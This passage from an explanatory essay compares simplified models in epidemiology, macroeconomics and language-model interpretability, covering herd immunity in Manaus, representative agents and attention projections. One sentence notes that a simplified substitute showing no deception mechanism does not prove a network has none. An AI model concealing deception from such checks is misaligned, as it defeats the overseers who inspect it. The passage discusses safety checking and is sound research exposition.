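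Gabriela Gomes and colleagues argued in the same year that the threshold could be much lower. They calculated that it would fall below 10 per cent if CV were as high as 4. In a related paper, her group fitted models to the epidemic curves of several European countries and estimated thresholds of 10 to 20 per cent.

An epidemic curve can flatten because the most susceptible people have already had the disease or because people are staying at home. If a model fitted to the curve underestimates the change in behaviour, it will overestimate CV and make the population appear closer to herd immunity than it is.

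CV may also change. In 2021 Alexei Tkachenko, Sergei Maslov, Nigel Goldenfeld and colleagues pointed out that people's social activity varies over time. An epidemic slows when it has infected most of the people who are currently very active, but others later become active in their place, so the protection that comes from differences between people is partly temporary.

### Manaus

The Brazilian city of Manaus, which has about two million people, had a severe and largely uncontrolled epidemic in the spring of 2020. Lewis Buss and colleagues found antibodies in 44 per cent of blood donors' samples from June. They estimated that 66 per cent of the population had caught the virus by June and 76 per cent by October, after correcting for infected people who never develop detectable antibodies or lose them within months. Both estimates are above the 60 per cent threshold for a uniform population,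 so the epidemic should not have been able to grow again. But hospital admissions for COVID-19 rose from 552 in the first 19 days of December to 3,431 in the first 19 days of January 2021, and hospitals ran out of oxygen.

Ester Sabino and colleagues set out four possible explanations that month, which could all be true at once. The estimate of past infections might have been too high, immunity might have waned, a new variant might have evaded immunity, or it might have spread more easily.

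The estimate was open to doubt because blood donors are not a random sample of a city, and much of the 76 per cent came from the correction for lost antibodies. A finger-prick survey of households by Pedro Hallal and colleagues had found antibodies in less than a fifth of residents in mid-2020, although such tests miss many past infections. Immunity could also plausibly have waned in the roughly eight months between the two waves, but a fall in antibodies does not by itself show that people have lost protection.

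The evidence for the variant, later named Gamma, is more direct. From genetic and mortality data, Nuno Faria and colleagues estimated that it was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier strains, and that past infection gave 54 to 79 per cent as much protection against it as against those strains. Their lowest estimate of transmissibility raises R₀ from 2.5 to 4.25. If 76 per cent of the population really had been infected and their immunity had not waned, then even with the highest estimate of protection, past infection would protect the equivalent of only 60 per cent of the population. Each infected person would then infect 0.4 × 4.25 = 1.7 others in an evenly mixed population, so the variant could have caused a second wave even if the estimate of 76 per cent was correct.

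For this reason, the second wave does not show which herd immunity threshold was right for the original virus. The first wave is more informative. According to the table, an epidemic with R₀ = 2.5 and a CV of 2 would end after infecting 29 per cent of the population, even if nobody took precautions. In Manaus, 44 per cent of donors had antibodies in June. If donors were at all representative, a CV of 2 is too high for the city.

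Researchers can use the same model to estimate CV from the size of the first wave. If 76 per cent of the population caught the virus, CV was about 0.6 and the threshold was 48 per cent. If only 44 per cent did, CV was about 1.4 and the threshold was 26 per cent. The estimated threshold therefore depends heavily on how they correct for lost antibodies. Any precautions people took would make both estimates of CV too high.

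The uniform model ignores differences between people, but it errs on the side of caution by overestimating how many must be infected before the epidemic shrinks. The gamma model includes these differences but depends on a parameter that nobody had measured well. An official who believed that CV was 2 would have expected the epidemic to shrink once 17 per cent of people had been infected. If CV was really 0.6, each infected person at that point would still have infected about 1.9 others.

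## Economies: one imaginary consumer in place of millions

Many models of a national economy replace all the country's households with one imaginary consumer, the representative agent, who receives the whole national income and spends it as well as possible. The full system is the millions of households, each with its own income and tastes, and the reduction map adds up what they earn and buy.

The idea goes back to Alfred Marshall, who, according to Hartley (1996) in *Retrospectives*, imagined a "representative firm" so that he could draw a supply curve for an industry whose firms differed. Critics objected that this ignored important differences, and economists abandoned it. According to Kirman (1992) in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, it came back because economists wanted to derive the behaviour of an economy from individuals who each do the best they can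 within a budget. They also wanted every economy to have a single stable equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market and to which prices return after a disturbance. If there are several equilibria, economists cannot tell from the model which one a new tax will lead to. An economy with one textbook consumer always has exactly one equilibrium, which is stable.

### When adding up works

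In 1953 William Gorman gave a condition under which total demand depends only on prices and total income. Each person i's demand for a good must have the form

aᵢ(p) + b(p) × incomeᵢ,

where p stands for the prices. The first term may differ from person to person, but b may not, so everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way. Adding up gives

Σaᵢ(p) + b(p) × total income,

and who has the income makes no difference. This is the closure test again, since two distributions of income with the same total must lead to the same purchases. Real households fail it, because a poor family spends more of an extra pound on food than a rich one does.

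Other conditions also work, such as each person dividing spending between goods in proportions that do not change with income, while everyone's share of total income stays fixed. Kirman thinks few economists would find any of these conditions plausible. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require the representative's preferences to have the same form as the population's, and find this possible only if utility is linear, meaning that a tenth helping of something is worth as much as the first.

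### Two consistent people with an inconsistent total

Textbook consumers obey a rule of consistent choice called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who buys basket x when basket y is affordable never buys y when x is affordable. The combined purchases of two people can violate this axiom even when each person obeys it.

Suppose A and B each have an income of 8 and buy only rice and bread:

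| Prices (rice, bread) | A buys | B buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 0) | (2.5, 3) | (6.5, 3) |
| (1, 2) | (3, 2.5) | (0, 4) | (3, 6.5) |

A's choices are consistent. At the second prices, A chose (3, 2.5) although the first basket would have cost only 4. At the first prices, A could not afford (3, 2.5), which would have cost 8.5. B's choices are consistent for the same reason, with the goods reversed. At the first prices, B chose (2.5, 3) although (0, 4) would have cost only 4. At the second prices, B could not afford (2.5, 3), which would have cost 8.5.

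If the totals were the choices of one consumer with an income of 16, that consumer would have bought (6.5, 3) at the first prices, when (3, 6.5) cost 12.5, and (3, 6.5) at the second prices, when (6.5, 3) cost 12.5. No rational consumer could have made both choices, because each basket was affordable, with money to spare, when the other was chosen.

Together, A and B buy more than twice as much rice when it costs 2 as when it costs 1 because of how each spends the money saved when a good becomes cheaper. When the price of rice halves, A's original basket costs 4 instead of 8. A spends the whole saving on bread, even though bread has become more expensive, and gives up one unit of rice to buy more bread. When bread becomes cheap instead, B does the same with the goods reversed.

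Since both incomes stay at 8, prices alone determine the totals. An economist could write a correct equation for these totals, but it would not necessarily describe a rational person.

### What survives in the total

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s how little of individual rationality carries over to a whole economy. Their results concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they already own. As Kirman explains, only three properties are certain to survive when we add up textbook consumers:

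1. Total excess demand changes smoothly with prices, without jumps.
2. Its total value is zero, because nobody can spend more than their goods are worth.
3. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that these are the only restrictions. For any function with the three properties and any minimum price above zero, however small, there is a group of textbook consumers whose total excess demand is exactly that function as long as no price falls below the minimum.

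With two goods, this means that almost any continuous curve is possible. For example, let p be the price of rice relative to bread, and let the excess demand for rice be

−(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3).

Suppose supply equals demand at prices of 1, 2 and 3, and the price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. A price that starts at 1.9 then falls to 1, and one that starts at 2.1 rises to 3. A model with a representative agent has only one equilibrium, so it would leave out both the threshold at 2 and the possibility that a small disturbance leads to a very different price.

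Making people more alike does not help unless they become identical. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that total demand can still take any of these forms when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. Greater differences between people sometimes help. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even though this need not be true of each person. This is an emergent law in the strict sense, but Kirman says the income distribution Hildenbrand assumed was not realistic. Jean-Michel Grandmont obtained a similar result for widely spread preferences. His example requires people to keep within their budgets but not to choose rationally.

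The theorem doesn't establish how often the outcomes it allows occur. Walsh and Young (2025), in *Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith*, looked for multiple equilibria in a standard model of households that save against the risk of losing income. They solved the model repeatedly with random parameters and found hundreds of cases. All of them required a small chance of a disastrous fall in income, fairly high risk aversion, and capital that wore out quickly. In some cases the economy could move to an equilibrium with less inequality in which most people were worse off, even though nothing fundamental had changed.

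### A policy that everyone rejects

Even if a representative agent reproduces total purchases perfectly, its preferences may be a bad guide to what people want. Kirman reports that Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984. Another example involves two people, C and D, who always have equal incomes. C first buys one unit of bread, then spends three quarters of the remaining money on rice and a quarter on bread. D first buys one unit of rice, then spends a quarter of the remaining money on rice and three quarters on bread.

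If x is the amount of rice a person buys and y the amount of bread, C chooses the affordable combination that maximises x³(y − 1), and D chooses the one that maximises (x − 1)y³. Together they always buy what one consumer would buy by taking 1.5 units of each good and splitting the remaining money equally between the two, as long as incomes cover these minimum amounts. This representative agent maximises (X − 1.5)(Y − 1.5), where X and Y are the total amounts of rice and bread.

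Suppose both goods cost 16 and each person has an income of 56.8. A proposed policy would cut the price of rice to 1 but also cut each income to 21. The baskets and their values would be:

| | Before: rice, bread | After: rice, bread | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.91, 1.64 | 3.75, 1.08 | 4.46 | 4.12 |
| D | 1.64, 1.91 | 6.00, 0.94 | 4.46 | 4.12 |
| Representative agent | 3.55, 3.55 | 9.75, 2.02 | 4.20 | 4.25 |

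Within each row, a higher value means a preferred basket, but values can't be compared across rows. C and D both reject the policy, but the representative agent prefers it. An economist who relied on the representative agent would therefore recommend a policy that makes both people worse off. The economist couldn't discover the mistake from data on total purchases, because the representative agent predicts those totals exactly.

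Kirman also objects that a representative agent may stop representing people once a policy affects them differently. If the government takes 1 from C and gives it to D, total income stays the same, so the representative agent's purchases do not change. But C spends 0.75 less on rice and D only 0.25 more, so total spending on rice falls by 0.5. C and D looked like one consumer only because their incomes were equal. Policies are often meant to affect some people more than others.

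His remaining objection is that when a representative-agent model fails a test against data, the reason is unclear. The theory of how people choose may be wrong, or it may be right but people's combined choices may not match those of any single person. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, illustrate the problem with a simulated economy of varied households. To explain its total employment, consumption and wages as one household's choices, they would have had to give that household preferences that were unstable or violated standard assumptions. Economists often get the same result with American data.

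### How interest rates affect spending

Central banks use models of the whole economy to estimate the effects of changing interest rates. A cut directly encourages households to spend more now, because saving pays less and borrowing costs less. It also raises their spending indirectly, because the extra spending creates work and wages, which people also spend.

Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, compared the two effects in models with different kinds of household. In the simplest model with a representative agent, the direct effect's share of the total is

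η/(ρ + η),

where η is the rate at which the interest rate returns to normal and ρ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. With realistic quarterly values of 0.5 and 0.005, the share is 99 per cent. The indirect effect is tiny because the agent saves nearly all of any temporary income. In this model, ρ is also the fraction of extra income that the agent spends, so a windfall of $500 would raise spending by about $2.50 in a quarter. Studies of American tax rebates suggest that real households spend 15 to 25 per cent, or $75 to $125.

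Some models add a second type of household that spends its whole income as it arrives. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that such households make up about 30 per cent of the American population. Their own model has a full range of households, which hold both money they can spend at once and assets, such as homes, that are costly to sell. Many own valuable assets but have almost no money they can spend at once. On average, the model's households spend 16 per cent of a $500 payment within a quarter.

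| Households in the model | Total response of spending (elasticity) | Direct share |
|---|---|---|
| One representative agent | 0.7 to 2.1 | 94–99% |
| Two types | 2.0 to 2.8 | 50–69% |
| Full range | 2.9 | about 20% |

These shares come from models, and nobody has measured them directly. But the model with varied households agrees better with the tax-rebate studies, and with evidence that total spending responds little to interest rates after accounting for changes in income. In variations on the model, the direct share stayed close to a fifth. But Alves, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK*, found that the size of the total response can rise or fall depending on whose wages change most when total income changes.

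The difference matters to a central bank. In a model with a representative agent, cutting interest rates is enough to raise spending, but when households vary, the central bank relies on employers, banks and the government to turn the cut into higher incomes. For example, lower rates reduce the interest on government debt, and the effect on spending depends on what the government does with the money it saves. This makes no difference to a representative agent, who receives less interest but expects to pay correspondingly less tax. A representative agent also responds equally to a large, brief cut and a small, lasting one of the same cumulative size, whereas in the model with varied households the large, brief cut can raise spending more.

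### When the total comes out right anyway

In 2015, Iván Werning defended a weaker use of the representative agent. According to Kaplan and colleagues, he showed that under certain conditions, total spending in an economy of varied households responds to interest rates exactly as it would in an economy with a single representative agent.

The model with two types of household shows why. Let Λ be the fraction of households that spend all their income, Y income per household, and S the spending of each household that saves. If everything produced is consumed, income equals total spending:

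Y = ΛY + (1 − Λ)S.

This simplifies to Y = S for any Λ below 1, so the savers alone determine total spending, and they respond to interest rates just as a representative agent would. The other households weaken the direct effect because they ignore interest rates, but they strengthen the indirect effect by the same amount.

The representative agent then gives the right total for the wrong reason, which is harmless until something disturbs the balance. Suppose the government passes its savings on interest to households, and those that spend everything receive a fraction Λᵀ of them. The response of spending then increases by

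(Λᵀ/(1 − Λ)) × (government debt/output).

If Λ and Λᵀ are both 0.3 and debt equals one quarter's output, this adds 0.43 to a response of 2. The balance also depends on labour supply. In Florin Bilbiie's model with two types of household, where people choose their hours, it holds only if they will work any number of extra hours at the going wage. Werning himself argued that, in plausible cases, households that differ from one another respond to interest rates more strongly than a representative agent does.

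### Mean wealth nearly suffices

*Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) is the best-known evidence that inequality may matter little for some economy-wide totals. In its model, households face income risks they cannot insure against, and the productivity of the whole economy varies. A full description of this economy at any moment includes the whole distribution of wealth. Krusell and Smith could still predict total capital very accurately from just productivity and the previous period's total capital (or, equivalently, mean wealth).

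Preston and Roca (2006) explain this by showing that each household's saving depends almost linearly on its own wealth. If everyone saved exactly the same fraction of an extra pound of wealth, Gorman's algebra would apply, and total saving would depend only on total wealth. Households come close to meeting this condition, so the reduced model is nearly closed.

Krusell and Smith's result does not justify replacing the households with one consumer. They still calculated the choices of many different households, and found only that mean wealth was enough to forecast the total capital stock. The result does not extend to every total, because households with no wealth add nothing to the capital stock but still spend. In the model of Kaplan and colleagues, households without ready money account for 20 per cent of consumption and respond to an interest rate cut about three times as strongly as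 the rest.

### An almost perfect fit

Economists often judged forecasting equations like Krusell and Smith's by R², the share of the variation in the data that an equation accounts for. A perfect fit gives an R² of 1, and Krusell and Smith's equation has 0.999997. In *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion* (2010), Den Haan showed that even values this close to 1 are weak evidence of accuracy.

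He took data from an economy like Krusell and Smith's and deliberately spoiled the equation. It predicts the logarithm of capital from productivity and the previous period's value, and he lowered the weight on the previous value while keeping the average error at zero. His lecture slides, *Accuracy of models with heterogeneous agents* (2010), give the results:

| Weight on previous capital | R² | Fluctuations in capital that the equation implies (standard deviation) |
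|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (original) | 0.999997 | 2.48% |
| 0.954 | 0.9999 | 2.17% |
| 0.932 | 0.999 | 1.74% |
| 0.864 | 0.99 | 1.13% |

The true fluctuations are more than twice as large as the equation predicts when its R² is 0.99, and still 14 per cent larger when its R² is 0.9999.

R² misses this because each prediction starts from the true value of capital one period earlier. Capital changes slowly, so even a poor equation gives a close answer after one step. A forecaster has no true future values to start from, so the errors build up. After 20 periods, more than 40 per cent of a disturbance to capital remains under the original equation, but only about 5 per cent when the weight is 0.864.

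Den Haan proposes giving the equation only the starting state and the productivity shocks, letting it run on its own predictions, and looking for its largest error. In one experiment, he generated data from a law whose persistence varied with the state of the economy and fitted an equation with constant persistence. R² was at least 0.9998 in every repetition, but when the equation ran on its own predictions, its largest error was always at least 1.8 per cent, in a series with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent.

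Krusell and Smith's own result passes the stricter test, with a maximum error of 0.114 per cent. They had also checked forecasts 100 periods ahead, which Den Haan considers an equally powerful test. His criticism therefore applies to economists who used the method for other economies and reported only R².

### What people inside the model know

In these models, households have to forecast the economy to decide how much to save. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that households' forecasts match the model's own predictions. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that economists should drop this assumption for prices, including wages and interest rates. Future prices depend on the whole distribution of wealth, which may take 100,000 numbers to describe on a computer, so a rational household considering a mortgage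 would have to forecast everyone else's assets. Specialists struggle to solve the resulting equations, so Moll thinks it implausible that ordinary families solve them.

A household cannot rationally forecast future prices from current prices alone, because two economies with the same wage and interest rate today can have different distributions of wealth, and therefore different prices tomorrow. In Krusell and Smith's shortcut, households forecast from mean wealth, but Moll knows of no evidence that people use mean wealth to forecast interest rates.

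He proposes instead that model households forecast prices directly, though imperfectly. The model would keep the full distribution of wealth and simplify only how households understand the economy. He expects this to make financial crises easier to study. Many current methods are unsuitable for crises because they assume that the economy stays close to its normal state or responds in proportion to shocks.

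People's forecasts can be wrong in endless ways, and an economist has to choose one. Moll sets three conditions for a forecasting rule: it must make the model easier to solve, agree with surveys of what people expect, and change when policy changes. The last condition comes from Robert Lucas, who warned that people revise their expectations under a new policy, so a rule fitted to past behaviour may fail just when a government relies on it. Moll suggests several candidates, including rules that people learn from experience, but does not claim that any yet meets all three conditions.

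## A small language model projected onto a few dimensions

Researchers run a risk like the one Lucas described when they simplify a neural network using familiar inputs and then use the simplified model to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar ones. Unlike economists, they can read every number inside the full system and rerun it on any input, so they can check the simplified model directly. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this for small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They found simplified models that agreed with the network almost perfectly on familiar inputs but diverged from it on new ones.

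### How a transformer works

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single character. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token by a list of numbers called a vector or hidden state. At first, the vector encodes only the token's identity and its position in the text. A series of layers then updates the vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's updated vector.

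Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies each vector by tables of numbers learned in training, which produces a query, a key and a value for each position. To update position i, the head compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each position j up to and including i. The comparison multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products, which gives a score qᵢ · kⱼ. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

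weight of j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / (sum of exp(qᵢ · kₗ) over every position l up to i).

This weighted average of the values goes into the new vector at position i. The second part of the layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, then processes each vector separately.

To explain what an attention head does, a researcher has to find out what its keys and queries encode, because they determine which earlier tokens affect a prediction. Nobody can picture vectors with dozens or hundreds of entries, so researchers often find the few directions in which the vectors vary most and plot the vectors along only those. Any interpretation of the plot assumes that these directions contain what the network uses.

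Researchers can test this assumption by replacing the keys and queries with their simplified versions, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and comparing this substitute model's predictions with the original's. The result matters if they want to use substitutes to check whether a network is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that finding no mechanism for deception in a substitute does not establish that the original has none.

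### A network that matches brackets

Friedman and colleagues began with a task that has a known solution. Their sentences consist of brackets of 20 types, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. As in ordinary language and computer code, structures can be nested, and a token can depend on another one far away. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. They trained a transformer on 200,000 sentences with depths of up to 10. It had two layers with one attention head each, and its vectors had 32 entries.

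Yao and colleagues had already worked out by hand how two layers can solve this task. The first layer gives equal weight to every position so far. If opening brackets have the value +1 and closing brackets −1, the average at position t is the depth divided by t. After ( [ ] { }, for example, the average is 1/5, so the depth is 1. The perceptron turns this average into a code for the depth, and the second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. In this example that bracket is round, so the next closing bracket must be round.

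The trained network seemed to have learned a similar method. When the researchers plotted the second layer's keys and queries along their main directions, each point's direction from the centre indicated its depth, and its distance from the centre indicated its position in the sentence. Another direction separated odd depths from even ones.

They then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

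1. **Projection.** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences, found the main directions by singular value decomposition, and kept only the first few.
2. **Clustering.** They sorted the keys into groups, did the same for the queries, and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
3. **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the position with the highest score. This method does not depend on any sample of data.

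The tests used three kinds of new sentence. Some had a pattern of opening and closing brackets that occurred in the training data, but with different types of bracket. Others had new patterns, and the rest had greater depths, up to 20. The researchers scored the original network's accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners, and also measured how often each substitute made the same prediction as the original:

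| Test sentences | Accuracy of the original | Agreement when four dimensions remain | Effect of one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | 100% | Nearly 100% | Close agreement |
| New structures | Nearly 100% | Considerably lower | Close agreement |
| Greater depth | About 75% | Lower | Less agreement, slightly higher accuracy |

Clustering failed in the same way as projection. A researcher who relied on either substitute would conclude that the network had learned the familiar patterns but not the general rule, even though it handled new patterns almost perfectly.

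One-hot attention has the opposite fault, overestimating how well the network copes with greater depth. In many of the original's errors on deep sentences, the correct bracket had the highest score but other positions took too much of the weight. If the correct bracket scores 5 more than every other position, it receives 94 per cent of the weight with ten competitors, but only 60 per cent with a hundred. One-hot attention always gives the highest-scoring bracket 100 per cent, which removes this kind of error. This substitute was faithful on new structures but not at greater depth, so passing one test on unfamiliar inputs did not guarantee that it would pass another.

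Part of the result is less surprising because the "familiar" sentences were unusually easy. Ten pairs of brackets can form 16,796 structures and 15 pairs can form nearly ten million, so only short sentences are likely to repeat a structure from the training data. None of the familiar sentences had more than 30 brackets. The researchers also tested fresh sentences from the same source as the training data. Almost all of these had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those on the longer sentences with new structures. An ordinary test on fresh data would therefore have revealed the failure on new structures. The more deeply nested sentences are a better test of what happens when conditions change.

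### What the projection loses

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the projection keeps coarse features, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but loses the finer distinctions that the network needs for harder sentences. On new structures, the substitutes often gave the most weight to a position an even number of places from the correct one. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depths of positions an even number of places apart are both odd or both even.

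A simplified calculation shows how such a substitute can pass the easy test. The score qᵢ · kⱼ is a sum over dimensions, so projection removes some of its terms. Suppose a head should attend to an opening bracket at depth 1. The kept dimensions add 8 points for any bracket at an odd depth and none for the others, and the dropped dimensions add 3 points for a depth of exactly 1. If a sentence has one opening bracket at depth 1 and one at depth 2, the correct bracket receives over 99.9 per cent of the weight with or without the dropped dimensions. If we add a bracket at depth 3, the original still gives the correct one 95 per cent, but the substitute gives it 50 per cent because it scores depths 1 and 3 equally. The projection has merged two states that the original treats differently, as the mean merged the two patches of land.

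The real network's errors fit this account. With eight dimensions, the substitute made many of the same mistakes as the original at depths of up to ten. At depths 11 and 12, it performed poorly where the original often succeeded. The researchers suspect that the network uses additional directions to represent greater depths, which a projection fitted only to shallower sentences would drop. They did not establish exactly how the network encodes those depths.

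Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, but a network can depend on a direction in which they vary very little. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both reliably, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a simplified version of such a network. With two components, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until it had at least four. The share of variance a projection retains can therefore be as misleading as the R² of an economic forecast.

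Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first account for more of the variance. The difference narrowed when researchers trained a network on the hard feature first. Friedman and colleagues expect that including unfamiliar inputs in the sample used to find the main directions will help in some cases, but a feature that varies little may still fall outside the first few directions.

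### Predicting computer code

For a more realistic test, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. Each transformer had four layers, four heads per layer, and 64-dimensional keys and queries. They projected the keys and queries of one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. The familiar inputs were ordinary new Java functions, which avoids the problem with the easy bracket sentences.

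Agreement was consistently higher for Java than for JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were absent from training. The difference was statistically significant, though the test compared only three trained networks. The difference was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, which require the network to find a particular earlier token. It was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby characters.

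One head had a much larger effect than the rest. It appeared to be an induction head, which makes a word more likely if it has occurred earlier in the text. When the researchers reduced it from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words fell to 75 per cent for Java and to as little as 61 per cent for unfamiliar languages. Someone studying the simplified head would therefore underestimate how well the network copies names in a new language.

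Some changes in the input caused no such gap. Agreement was about the same for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding text in human-written code often indicates which bracket comes next. The researchers also trained a model to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. They found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small one when the sequences were longer than in training.

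Agreement on familiar inputs is an average, so it can be high even when a substitute has a serious fault. If a substitute and the network disagree on 1 per cent of familiar inputs, and the inputs they disagree on become 40 times as common under new conditions, they will disagree on 40 per cent. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses this kind of reweighting to argue that no single simplified explanation can remain faithful under every distribution of inputs. Researchers cannot predict from this argument how often real changes will be harmful in this way, so they have to find out by testing.

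### Evidence from later and larger models

Friedman and colleagues note that they studied small models on a limited range of tasks and simplified one component at a time. Explanations of a network's behaviour often involve several components, and simplifying them all at once might cause larger errors. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication on a large language model, but several groups have studied related questions.

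In the closest follow-up, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) also used small models, training 270 transformers to classify strings of a single type of bracket. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required proper nesting. All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, but they gave different answers for strings such as )(, which satisfy only the first rule. A few instead classified these unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have misclassified half of the familiar strings that broke both rules.

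The researchers then forced every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions, which is a mean-field approximation of attention. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a test on familiar strings poorly predicted how much a network relied on attention for unfamiliar ones. In some networks, equal weighting improved accuracy on unfamiliar strings, as measured by the nesting rule.

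However, Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow by examining its attention on familiar strings. If a head's weights distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, the network usually followed the nesting rule, even when that head interfered with the rule. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal features to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs, and features with a causal role in the model's behaviour worked best. The two papers differ on how much causation matters, but both found useful information inside the network. It is also easier to predict which rule a network follows, or whether its answer is right, than to reproduce all its predictions, as a substitute must.

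Reducing keys and queries can work in a much larger model if the researcher chooses the right layers. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, removed components from the interaction between queries and keys in Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers. They ranked components by how strongly each could affect the scores and how much real text varied along it. Reducing four layers that were safe according to this ranking raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to 5.58. Reducing four other layers raised it to 8.11. The safe layers differed between tasks, though the tasks used different models. They measured how well the reduced models performed, not whether their outputs matched the original's, so a small loss in performance does not show that a reduced model makes the same mistakes.

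In a still larger model, a compact explanation carried over to some new subjects. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, identified a small set of heads in Llama-70B that select items from a list. When they copied these heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle from a different list, the model usually chose the fruit in the second list. Heads identified using types of object redirected the choice in 86 per cent of tests with types of object, 84 per cent with people's professions, 50 per cent with nationalities and 4 per cent with rhyming words. The heads also had little effect when the question came before the list, because the model then relied more on marking matches as it read the list. The researchers needed tests on new tasks and formats to find where their explanation stopped working.

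In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined why explanations can fail on new kinds of text. They studied a different simplification, which rebuilds hidden states from a large set of learned features, but the geometry is similar. On unfamiliar text, the main directions of the hidden states turn away from the ones the simplification was fitted to. Suppose the hidden states have a mean square of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. A projection onto the first direction loses 10 per cent of the total. If new text turns the main direction by 30 degrees, the same projection loses 9 sin² 30° + cos² 30° = 3, or 30 per cent.

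Lim and colleagues turned the learned features towards the new directions and then refitted them, using about 2,000 hidden states from the new text. Their score measured how much the model's output weakened when they removed the 32 features the explanation ranked highest. For GPT-2 Small, on prompts designed to provoke false statements, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.96. Turning the features without refitting them lowered the score to 0.44, so capturing the right directions was not enough to identify what the model used. For Llama-3.1-8B, the full method raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794. The method also needs a sample of the new text, so researchers cannot use it to prepare for inputs they have not anticipated.

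## Large language models replaced by readable substitutes

When Friedman and colleagues projected a small network onto a few dimensions, they lost features that the network needed for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who study large language models usually simplify them instead by describing each hidden state with a very long list of possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. This substitute has more variables than the network, but anyone studying a single prediction needs to consider only the active ones.

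### Superposition

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but when d is in the hundreds or thousands, it has far more directions that are nearly at right angles, and the network can use one for each concept.

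A hidden state can represent more features than it has numbers only if few features are active at once. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and represents three features by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the state along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative readings are interference, and ignoring everything below zero removes them. If the first two features are active, each with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the positive readings still identify the right two. If all three are active with equal strength, they cancel, and the state is the same as if none were active.

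### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these features from the hidden states. Its steps, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, set them out, are:

1. Encode the hidden state h as a list of activations, one for each feature. The list is typically much longer than h.
2. Keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.
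3. Multiply each remaining activation by its feature's direction and add up the results. The sum is the reconstruction ĥ.

In a common version, researchers train the autoencoder to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the activations).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder uses few features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Other versions fix the number of active features, k, and need no penalty.

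In the example with three directions, an autoencoder that measured the state along each direction and dropped negative readings would reconstruct a single active feature perfectly. If two features were active, the reconstruction would have the right direction but half the right length. Trained autoencoders do better but still leave an error.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective does not reward features for being understandable to people. Researchers label each feature after training, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. A label may describe something that only appears alongside what the feature represents in those texts, in which case it may fail on others.

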